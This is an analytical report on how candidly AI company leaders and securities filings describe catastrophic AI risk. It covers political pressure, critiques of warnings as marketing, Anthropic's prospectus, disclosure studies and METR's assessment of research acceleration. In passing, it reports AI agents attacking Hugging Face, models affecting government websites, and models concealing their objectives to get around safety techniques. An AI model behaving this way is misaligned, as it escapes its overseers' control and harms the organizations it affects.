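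Altman quickly agreed that developers should slow down, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman named two ways that AI could "go very badly" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). They were losing control of powerful systems and letting a few people or companies control them (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

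Amodei seems to have revised his view honestly. In January he wrote that much stronger action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". The Hugging Face attack and the faster pace of development were the kind of evidence he had said would change his mind. New evidence can also explain why the warnings about jobs and catastrophe diverged in 2026, since the labor market remained stable while AI agents began to misbehave in alarming ways.

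However, public anger could have affected the timing. Berkowitz described "a sudden surge of public and congressional outrage" after Coxon resigned, though he didn't think the essay was necessarily a direct response. If hostility did influence Amodei and Altman that week, it led them to say more about the danger.

Planned share sales don't explain the September warnings well. When Altman played down a jobs apocalypse in May, OpenAI was preparing to go public. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) reports that in September he said the company wouldn't go public that year, so he may have had less reason to sound reassuring. But Amodei gave his starkest warning while Anthropic was still preparing its share sale.

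Altman and Amodei both published new warnings on November 30. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman wanted to limit how much smarter than people AI could become. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. With the right choices, he wrote, people could make the risks "very small". That doesn't necessarily contradict his earlier odds of 10% to 25%. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% if developers are careful and 40% if they aren't, and that both are equally likely. The overall chance is then:

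0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%

Someone who believes all this can truthfully say that being careful makes the risk very small, but a listener who hears only that will be much more reassured than one who hears 21%.

### Executives who dismiss the danger

Many leaders of larger technology companies never joined these warnings. In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI soon becoming as capable as people. However, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed the extinction statement a month earlier.

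Jensen Huang of Nvidia has been especially dismissive. In a 2023 *New Yorker* profile, he compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. But at a public event described in the same profile, he acknowledged concerns about "doomsday AIs" and insisted that no AI should learn without a person involved.

Zuckerberg's reported private remarks are better evidence of a motive. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. This suggests that a technology executive wanted less talk about danger because he feared a political reaction, long before most people had an opinion on AI. It doesn't show that Zuckerberg understated the risk, since he may have thought it was tiny.

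### Pressure to say less

Politicians have also tried to quiet the developers that do give warnings. In October 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark published an essay that compared AI to a mysterious creature and admitted he was afraid of it. David Sacks of the White House then accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. A week later Amodei issued a statement stressing how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on, but three months after that he was warning about AI again in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

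A year later the complaints came from both parties. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported on October 24 that even officials who supported AI wished its leaders would "shut up and just build their products" safely. Lawmakers complained that executives switched between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei objecting to his "panic-inducing commentary". Another Republican, Senator John Curtis of Utah, called the industry out of touch and bad at explaining AI's value.

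The Democrats whom Curi quoted had different complaints. Representative Ro Khanna of California objected that executives like Altman wanted the world to accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political spending and its data centers. Neither asked for fewer warnings. Members of both parties were angry, but in these interviews only the Republicans complained that AI companies were alarming people or failing to persuade them.

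Officials were also angry with Anthropic for saying too little. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about them on October 8 and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews. Some regulators wondered whether AI companies released news on Friday nights to bury it before selling shares, or were just inexperienced.

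Washington was therefore making it riskier for developers both to give warnings and to stay silent. A developer that wanted to avoid trouble would have had to report actual incidents promptly and stop speculating about future ones, which would have left the public with little notice of dangers that hadn't yet caused harm. But Amodei and Altman both gave new warnings five weeks after Curi's article appeared.

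The government had not rewarded AI developers' earlier warnings either. Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Trump had "zero interest in hand-wringing about dystopian risks or public disdain". PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) likewise described political resistance to the industry's increasingly urgent warnings.

### Planning for the day after

Executives have also prepared in private for their warnings to come true. On October 9, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were planning for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. They thought the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

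This is valuable evidence about candor because it describes what companies were doing in private. For Anthropic, the private and public accounts roughly match. Amodei had given the same period of 6 to 12 months in September and described a disaster at least as large. The comparison is harder for OpenAI. Curi reported that many top AI researchers and executives considered a major incident inevitable, but an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's exercises did not treat their scenarios as inevitable. Curi didn't say which executives thought so, and a company can rehearse for a disaster without expecting one, so this doesn't establish that OpenAI was understating the risk.

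The planning shows that developers take a possible backlash seriously, but they responded mainly by hurrying to educate members of Congress. They knew that regulation had no chance of passing then, and wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. These briefings could become franker than anything the companies tell the public, though Curi's report doesn't show that this had happened.

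Expecting blame after a disaster can also be a reason to warn people beforehand. If hackers shut down the banks in 2027, Amodei can point to his September essay. But critics could also use the essay against him, just as they could have used the biologists' 1974 letter against them after an outbreak.

### Is danger a sales pitch?

Some critics think developers talk about catastrophe because it helps them. Suppose a developer announces that its next model might be able to take over the internet. An investor could reasonably conclude that such a model could also do a lot of profitable work. The developer has promised nothing, and nobody can prove it wrong if the disaster never happens. The announcement may also persuade legislators to require expensive safety tests. Tests that cost $50 million a year would take 0.5% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but all the revenue of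 a startup with $50 million. Strict rules could be especially hard on developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, because they can't recall a model after releasing it.

On this view, a coordinated slowdown would be even better for the leading company, because its rivals would have less chance to overtake it and everyone could spend less on the race. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked to slow it. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) wrote in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the companies' finances could be the real reason for their calls to slow down. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's argument would "stop open source" and concentrate enormous power with Anthropic. Nvidia had similarly accused Amodei of lobbying for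 regulatory capture in August 2025.

The usual reply to critics who call these warnings marketing is that most large technology companies play the danger down. If frightening people were good marketing, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Huang should have done it too. Their companies can also afford to comply with almost any safety law, and California's bill might have driven out smaller competitors. Yet Meta and Google opposed it, as did OpenAI, which should have been among the main beneficiaries if the critics were right.

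This reply counts against the claim that the whole industry exaggerates risk, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic does. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who builds AI, including developers of open models, so it would lose customers if governments restricted those developers. Anthropic competes with them and could gain from the restrictions. A company could also profit from warning about a danger it sincerely believes in.

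A better test of sincerity is whether developers make sacrifices that a marketing department wouldn't. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access and let them report incidents, which could expose embarrassing facts. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman told an interviewer that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow work on a new model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. These actions demand more of the companies than essays do, although a six-week delay is a modest sacrifice if the alternative might be a catastrophe. They make it unlikely that the warnings are only marketing, though self-interest may still affect which remedies the companies propose.

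### Are the warnings too mild?

Other critics accuse even the most outspoken developers of saying too little. Olson noted that Amodei had told television interviewers he agreed with Coxon. If he really did, she argued, he would halt his most advanced research, especially work on AI that can build its own successors. She cited biologists' 1974 moratorium as a precedent. She also pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had, for competitive reasons, obscured details of how their models process information, which made the models harder for others to monitor.

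Amodei's answer to the first point is that if careful developers stopped, authoritarian governments or less careful companies would build the technology anyway. Someone can believe this and still be very afraid, so continuing to build AI doesn't prove Amodei is insincere. But his answer doesn't explain why developers should make their models harder to monitor.

Critics have also complained about the tone of Amodei's essays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was frustrated that Amodei felt obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential, and that he asserted, without arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, worried that people who skimmed the January essay might not realize that Amodei saw a substantial possibility of most people dying.

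Greenblatt also wished that Amodei had separated what he thought a reasonable government should do from what he thought was politically possible. He guessed that Amodei privately considered very strong government action justified without further evidence of risk, as long as there was enough political will to avoid a backlash. If Greenblatt is right, the January essay was candid about the danger, but fear of a backlash kept Amodei from being candid about the remedy. Amodei did acknowledge a "decent chance" that the world would eventually need much more significant action.

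### Why the companies differ

| Company | What its leaders have said about catastrophe | Main business interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warned from the start, most urgently in late 2026 | Sells its own models |
| OpenAI | Warned until 2023, sounded more hopeful afterward, then warned again in 2026 | Sells its own models |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Musk has warned of extinction for more than a decade | Sells its own models, and data center capacity to Anthropic |
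| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed the 2023 statement but has said less than Altman or Amodei | Belongs to a company with many other products |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | Chief executives and founders mostly dismissed the danger or stayed quiet | Sell advertising, software or computing |
| Nvidia | Huang has mostly dismissed it | Sells chips to AI developers |

Neither public hostility nor political pressure explains these differences well. Musk and Zuckerberg were much more unpopular than Altman or Amodei in Navigator's October 2026 poll, yet Musk has warned of catastrophe for years and Zuckerberg has made light of it. Anthropic and OpenAI said more about catastrophe even though the Trump administration's impatience with such talk should have led every company to say less.

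Personal belief is a better explanation. Altman and Musk were warning about AI before they had AI companies to promote, and Amodei was working on its risks by 2016, several years before he co-founded Anthropic. Business interests fit the pattern too, since Nvidia would lose sales if governments slowed AI down. Belief and business interests are hard to separate because people who were unusually worried about AI founded several of the companies that specialize in it. But what a company sells can't explain everything, since OpenAI and Anthropic sold similar products in 2024 and 2025 while Altman sounded far more hopeful than Amodei.

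Hostility may have had more effect on when developers spoke and how they presented the danger. It could help explain why Amodei discusses cures for disease before rogue agents, although he has believed in those benefits for as long as he has worked on AI. In September 2026, public alarm probably led developers to say more, on balance. Amodei might never have gone on television to agree that AI's builders fear it could kill everyone if one of his employees hadn't quit and said so first.

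## Do filings and safety reports say what speeches leave out?

In 2026 Anthropic and SpaceX both had to describe the dangers of AI in securities filings, whose readers could sue them for omissions. Executives run much less legal risk in an essay or a television interview, so a filing may reveal dangers that a company leaves out of its public remarks. Anthropic's filing disclosed few dangers that Dario Amodei had not already described in his essays. The more serious gaps were in what the company published about the pace of its research and in how promptly it reported its models' misbehavior.

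### Writing for readers who can sue

American securities law requires public companies to disclose their material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. If a filing is false or incomplete, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can take action, shareholders can sue, and executives may face criminal charges. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies.

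A warning also protects the company that gives it. Wang (2026), writing for Reuters, noted that risk factors shield companies from later liability as well as informing investors. If the danger comes true, the company can show that it disclosed it. In the disclosure model, the law raises the penalty for silence and reduces the downside of speaking, regardless of public mood.

If a company's lawyers see a 1% chance that some danger will lead to a $1 billion shareholder lawsuit, leaving out the warning has an expected cost of $10 million. Adding a paragraph to a filing of several hundred pages costs almost nothing, so the lawyers will add it even if every executive thinks the danger is remote.

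A warning in a filing is therefore weak evidence of what executives believe. Imagine that companies list a danger 95% of the time when their executives take it seriously and 80% of the time when they don't. An outsider who began with a 50% belief that the executives were worried should raise it only slightly after reading the warning:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

If the warning were missing, the outsider's belief should fall much further, to 20%. Omissions from a filing can reveal more than warnings do.

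Cybersecurity offers a precedent. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found companies were more likely to suffer breaches later if they had warned about cyberattacks. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to give the warning whether or not they were especially exposed.

Filings can still correct what an executive says elsewhere. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) found the company's filing far more cautious than Elon Musk's recent public remarks. In its amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, SpaceX warned that its plans for AI data centers in orbit and settlements on the Moon and Mars might never become commercially viable, and said that nobody had ever tried to run AI computers in orbit. The same document describes a billion shares that Musk will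 fully own only if the company reaches certain market values and founds a Martian colony of at least a million people. These warnings are about profits, not public safety, but they came within weeks of Musk's more confident remarks.

### Anthropic's prospectus

In September, Semafor (2026) asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* how lawyers would word the risk of ending civilization in an offering document. Anthropic's offering document came out on October 26. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, its risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 for Meta when it went public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX.

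Companies about to go public commonly list a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The length of Anthropic's list therefore doesn't show candor by itself, and much of the list is routine, such as the risk of losing key staff or running short of computing power.

The other risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 are not routine. The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company acknowledged this concern existed even "within our organization". Anthropic also warned that AI could help people make weapons, and that it could concentrate wealth and power in ways that harm society.

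Amodei had already discussed most of these dangers in public, often in more detail.

| Subject | What Amodei had said in public | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | A 10% to 25% chance in 2023, and 25% in 2025 | AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks |
| Rogue agents | A swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | Autonomous systems could do harm at scale without human intervention |
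| Pace of progress | AI was speeding up its own development, so developers should slow down | Progress could outrun the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard its models |
| Jobs | Half of entry-level office jobs could go within one to five years | Job displacement could become a cost to the company |

The warnings that Nolan and Ortutay quote from the filing contain no probabilities or dates. Investors had to look up interviews with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to learn how likely he thought a catastrophe was. On these subjects, the company didn't tell investors anything that Amodei was hiding from the public.

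Other passages are less dramatic but more useful for judging the company's safety claims. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including research on safety. It said that misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue aims the company didn't intend, could undermine that work, introduce flaws into the training of later models, or end up "operating outside of our intended controls". The company added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline. If that is right, reassuring test results in the company's safety reports deserve less weight.

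Anthropic also warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

Commentators disagreed about how frank these risk disclosures were. Nolan called them perhaps the wildest set ever from a company trying to go public. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem, and played down the danger "quite a lot". Both judgments can be right, because Nolan was comparing Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz expected it to convey how serious the danger was. Semafor had reported in September that one Anthropic employee put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. A brief, general warning gives investors little sense that anyone at the company holds such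 a view.

Mowshowitz's reading also suggests that filings may not be grimmer than speeches, contrary to the usual assumption. A company's lawyers want it to mention every danger, but its bankers want to sell shares. Investors may be especially wary of a company that would give up profits for safety, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had also played down its willingness to do that. He concluded from the filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow down its research unless the rest of the industry did. But Amodei announced a training delay five weeks later, which suggests that the company was willing to make at least a small sacrifice on its own.

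### What Anthropic and SpaceX said about backlash

Anthropic told investors that an accident with any company's advanced AI could cause "public backlash" and sweeping regulation, even if its own models didn't cause the accident. It also said that controversy over data centers' use of land, water and power could lead regulators to impose new requirements or charges.

Anthropic also warned in its IPO filing that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company had recent experience of this. In February, after it refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon also designated the company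 a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. This is unusually direct evidence that a developer thinks candor can hurt it. The company accepted at least some of that risk, since Amodei published another warning about AI on November 30. But a company's lawyers could use the same reasoning to persuade a less outspoken chief executive to say nothing.

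SpaceX's prospectus also warned of philosophical opposition to AI itself, though press reports disagreed about whether it did. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* said that the prospectus didn't appear to mention such opposition, but Axios quoted the warning, which is on page 49 and refers to disruption, restrictions and unrest. On the same page, SpaceX said that scrutiny of data centers' ecological footprint could lead to "community opposition". Earlier in the prospectus, it said that failing to address concerns about the responsible use of AI could undermine public confidence and slow sales.

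Gizmodo was more accurate about emphasis. SpaceX's warning about disruption is a single sentence near the end of a long passage on inaccurate and harmful AI output. The company gave much more detail about harms that had already brought it legal trouble. It disclosed investigations and lawsuits over allegations that people had used its AI products to create explicit images of others without their consent, and over allegations involving sexualized images of children. It also described legal action over gas turbines that power its data centers in Southaven, Mississippi.

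### Risks to investors and risks to everyone else

The main criticism of these filings centers on how vaguely they warn about harm to society compared with their detailed warnings about lawsuits. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argued that Anthropic's prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but leaves out the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. Even catastrophe and job losses appear as possible expenses for Anthropic. The company mentioned overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and never mentioned deskilling, the loss of abilities that people leave to a machine.

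Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". The proposal has some basis in the company's legal form. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Delaware law also requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti said Anthropic's disclosures so far had described effort rather than results.

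Chakravorti also runs a register of 103 AI harms and risks, and he cited examples from it that he said the prospectus left out. They include a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm, a Polish doctor whose skills declined, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing content. These cases support the idea that investors' documents miss many of the people AI affects. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic left out anything about its own products, since the Kenyan case, for example, concerned OpenAI's ChatGPT.

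Three studies have tested whether companies in general disclose AI's risks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand and found that all but two concerned AI.

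These warnings averaged 2.7 sentences per company, and the researchers found many of them generic. Legal and competitive risks were the most common in a close reading of 50 companies' filings. Across the whole sample, 26% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business. Some of these companies may face real dangers from other people's AI, but others probably added a standard warning because their lawyers advised it.

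*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond securities filings to 539 documents, including annual reports and statements of AI principles, from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model coded whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people reviewed the results. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. An estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

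They also compared these acknowledgments with the judgments of 272 experts on AI risk. Almost no company acknowledged several of the dangers the experts considered most severe, including AI with dangerous capabilities, competition that leads developers to neglect safety, and concentration of power among those who control AI. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

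Legal exposure explains that difference better than fear of public anger does, because admitting that a product may discriminate is embarrassing too. People who suffer discrimination can bring claims under long-standing laws, whereas misalignment has no comparable history in the courts. Some companies may also have thought misalignment was too remote to mention. The study didn't include developers that weren't listed on a stock exchange, such as Anthropic, which discussed misalignment at length.

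### When harm becomes a cost

Allmendinger and colleagues compared 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm with the warnings in 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. They sorted both into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could check a company's filings from before and after the event.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned investors about the type of risk in the chatbot case both before and after it happened, but did not disclose the type of harm the Turkish outlets suffered at either time.

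Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after the incident in 44.5% of cases, only afterward in 5.2%, and never in half. The share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed depended heavily on who suffered the harm, as follows:

| Kind of harm | Earlier incidents | More recent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 61% (2016–2019) | 19% (2024–2026) |
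| Discrimination or toxic content that demeans groups | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Harm to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Companies that list many risks will match more incidents by luck, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents 1,000 times. Companies had disclosed 1% of the harms to society beforehand, compared with the 29% expected by chance.

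Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm in a filing when somebody can make them pay for it. A person whose privacy a company violates can sue or complain to a regulator. Disinformation and concentrated power harm everyone, but they rarely give any one person a claim. However, the study examined disclosures rather than costs, so it can't rule out that some of these harms were expensive and companies didn't mention them.

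As the public grew warier of AI, companies warned about more of its dangers in documents that carry legal liability. Across all types of harm, the share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This trend is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that backlash silences companies. Public hostility may not have caused the improvement, since ChatGPT's success and new laws came in the same period.

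Companies were much less forthcoming about what had already happened, reporting the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). When they had already warned about a type of risk, they left the passage unchanged after 45% of incidents and reworded it without adding anything about the risk after another 44%. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its risk factors without acknowledging that the harm had already occurred. Describing something as a possibility after it has happened can mislead investors even when every word is accurate.

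The study has other limits. Two of Anthropic's Claude models did most of the coding, although the main model's coding closely matched a person's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. Matching by type also favors companies, because a vague sentence about AI errors can count as a warning of a fatal crash. The study covered only companies that file with the SEC, which excluded OpenAI, even though OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

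### What METR found

Outsiders usually can't check a developer's safety report against its internal data, but METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, was able to do this at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

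The speed of AI progress matters because people need time to test each model and fix its problems. If progress doubles in pace and safety work doesn't speed up as much, developers will know less about each new model when they start using it.

METR's criticism doesn't show that Anthropic told readers something it didn't believe. Staff may have measured the pace badly, or the evidence may have become clearer between August and October. But the company had a reason to prefer a low estimate, because its safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The error also counts against the view that Anthropic exaggerates its models' powers to attract investors, since a company with that aim would have been more likely to overstate the acceleration, especially shortly before selling shares.

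Anthropic gave investors a different account of the same subject in October. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan in its prospectus was "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself, and the company said it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. The August report had therefore given its readers too low an estimate of something Anthropic described to investors two months later as essential. This difference between audiences is more telling than any in the table of Amodei's warnings, though an honest revision during those two months could explain part of it.

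*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment to the prospectus in early November also added text on AI safety. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The timing suggests that METR's scrutiny may have influenced the statement, but Anthropic could already have been preparing it.

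Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, but Anthropic also has a good commercial reason to keep research methods from competitors, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. Fear of the public is a less likely motive, because Anthropic let METR publish the alarming conclusion.

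These redactions are less misleading than unannounced omissions because readers know that something is missing and that METR saw it before reaching its conclusion. Readers still have to trust METR, which depends on developers' cooperation for this kind of access. METR was willing to criticize the August report, which is some evidence that this dependence hasn't made it timid.

### Who heard about the incidents first

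Anthropic told officials about its models' effects on government websites a day before it told the public. If it already knew about the incidents when Amodei attended the gathering with President Trump in late September, it waited at least a week after an obvious opportunity to disclose them. In the prospectus, which investors received 17 days after the public announcement, Anthropic warned in general terms that models might operate outside its control.

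Anthropic's explanation that it briefed officials once it had finished its reviews has some merit, because early statements can be wrong. Metropolitan Edison made false statements on the first day at Three Mile Island partly because its managers didn't yet understand the accident. But a company can tell an affected agency that something has happened before it knows exactly why, and the agency may need to protect itself in the meantime. People who suspect AI companies of burying bad news on Friday nights before selling shares are also suggesting that the companies fear the reaction of investors rather than that of the angry public.

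OpenAI had less control over who learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the target was another company that could speak about it without OpenAI's approval. Amodei, a competitor, then gave the attack as one of his two main reasons for slowing AI development, so a large audience heard about OpenAI's failure from someone with no reason to minimize it.

OpenAI announced one danger before any harm had occurred, when it said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. But Altman said the company wouldn't go public in 2026, so outsiders could not expect a prospectus that year to compare with his speeches. They will also find it hard to learn about failures that stay inside a developer's computers, because no victim can report them. The public depends on the company, an evaluator with access, or an employee willing to talk.

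## Does open talk about risk make the public more hostile?

Anthropic's lawyers warned investors that opponents could use the company's statements about AI's dangers against it in court. Some investors and officials think such statements have already done wider damage by turning the public against AI. Every developer has a reason to keep quiet if they are right, but if they are wrong, a developer gains little from silence and may lose trust.

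### Who blames the warnings

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker accused Dario Amodei of fueling the public's dislike of AI. Baker feared this dislike was making business difficult for AI companies and would endanger American leadership in AI, Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*. Baker asked Amodei to try to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist*.

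David Sacks, then a White House adviser, made a broader accusation in November 2025, saying that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups funded by billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust (Fortune, 2025). Chris Lehane of OpenAI complained in April 2026 that irresponsible talk about AI had consequences. Even some critics of the industry partly blame its own statements. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, Krugman listed resentment of technology billionaires and fear of inequality among the causes, but added that AI companies had told people to expect very bad effects on workers.

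In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argued that naming a fear spreads it. By the 1930s airlines avoided advertisements that showed mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance work, because these might remind people of crashes. In the 1980s Pan Am advertised its security while terrorists were threatening transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that the industry stopped using the word "safe" because of the disaster. Gioino thought Anthropic was making a similar mistake with a television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a narrator asked whether people could trust AI.

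The airline story offers no data about AI, and it equally supports an argument against reassurance, since Pan Am promised safety and a bombing proved the promise false. Airlines also kept giving passengers safety briefings after they stopped mentioning safety in their advertising. An AI developer could likewise cut the tombstones from its commercials and still publish every alarming test result.

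### Amodei's answer

Amodei replied in a post on X on August 15. He agreed that the public had a negative view of AI, but blamed "a crisis of trust" that went back decades. He wrote that people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He didn't think a cheerful marketing campaign would help, because most people now found the promise that AI would cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet kept their big promises.

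Amodei also defended his warnings, arguing that for public credibility, honesty is "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring risks that people already sense are real (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He said his messages had been split about equally between risks and benefits, and that social media clips made him sound gloomier.

Amodei was defending his own conduct, and the decades-old distrust he cites can't by itself explain the worsening opinion of AI that several polls found in 2025 and 2026. It could explain why people believed the industry's warnings and dismissed its promises, but in that case the warnings still contributed to that decline. He had also accepted in January that wording matters, when he criticized warnings in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction".

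But his claim about credibility doesn't depend on his account of how the backlash developed. Honest warnings could preserve trust in Anthropic and still make people more afraid of AI.

### What the polls can't settle

Some distrust came before Amodei's best-known warning about jobs, which he gave in May 2025. In a Quinnipiac University (2025) poll that April, 73% of Americans said businesses weren't transparent enough about their use of AI. Amodei is also not well known enough to have turned most of the country against AI by himself, although his forecast may have reached many people who never learned his name.

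The timing of changes in opinion fits both sides of the dispute. The 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey found that Americans had cooled toward AI after two years of improving attitudes. Those two years followed the extinction statement of May 2023, so the industry's most famous warning of catastrophe did not start a steady decline. But Altman sounded more hopeful during much of that period, and Amodei's 2025 warning about jobs came before attitudes cooled. Baker could argue that opinion improved while the warnings were quieter and worsened when they grew louder.

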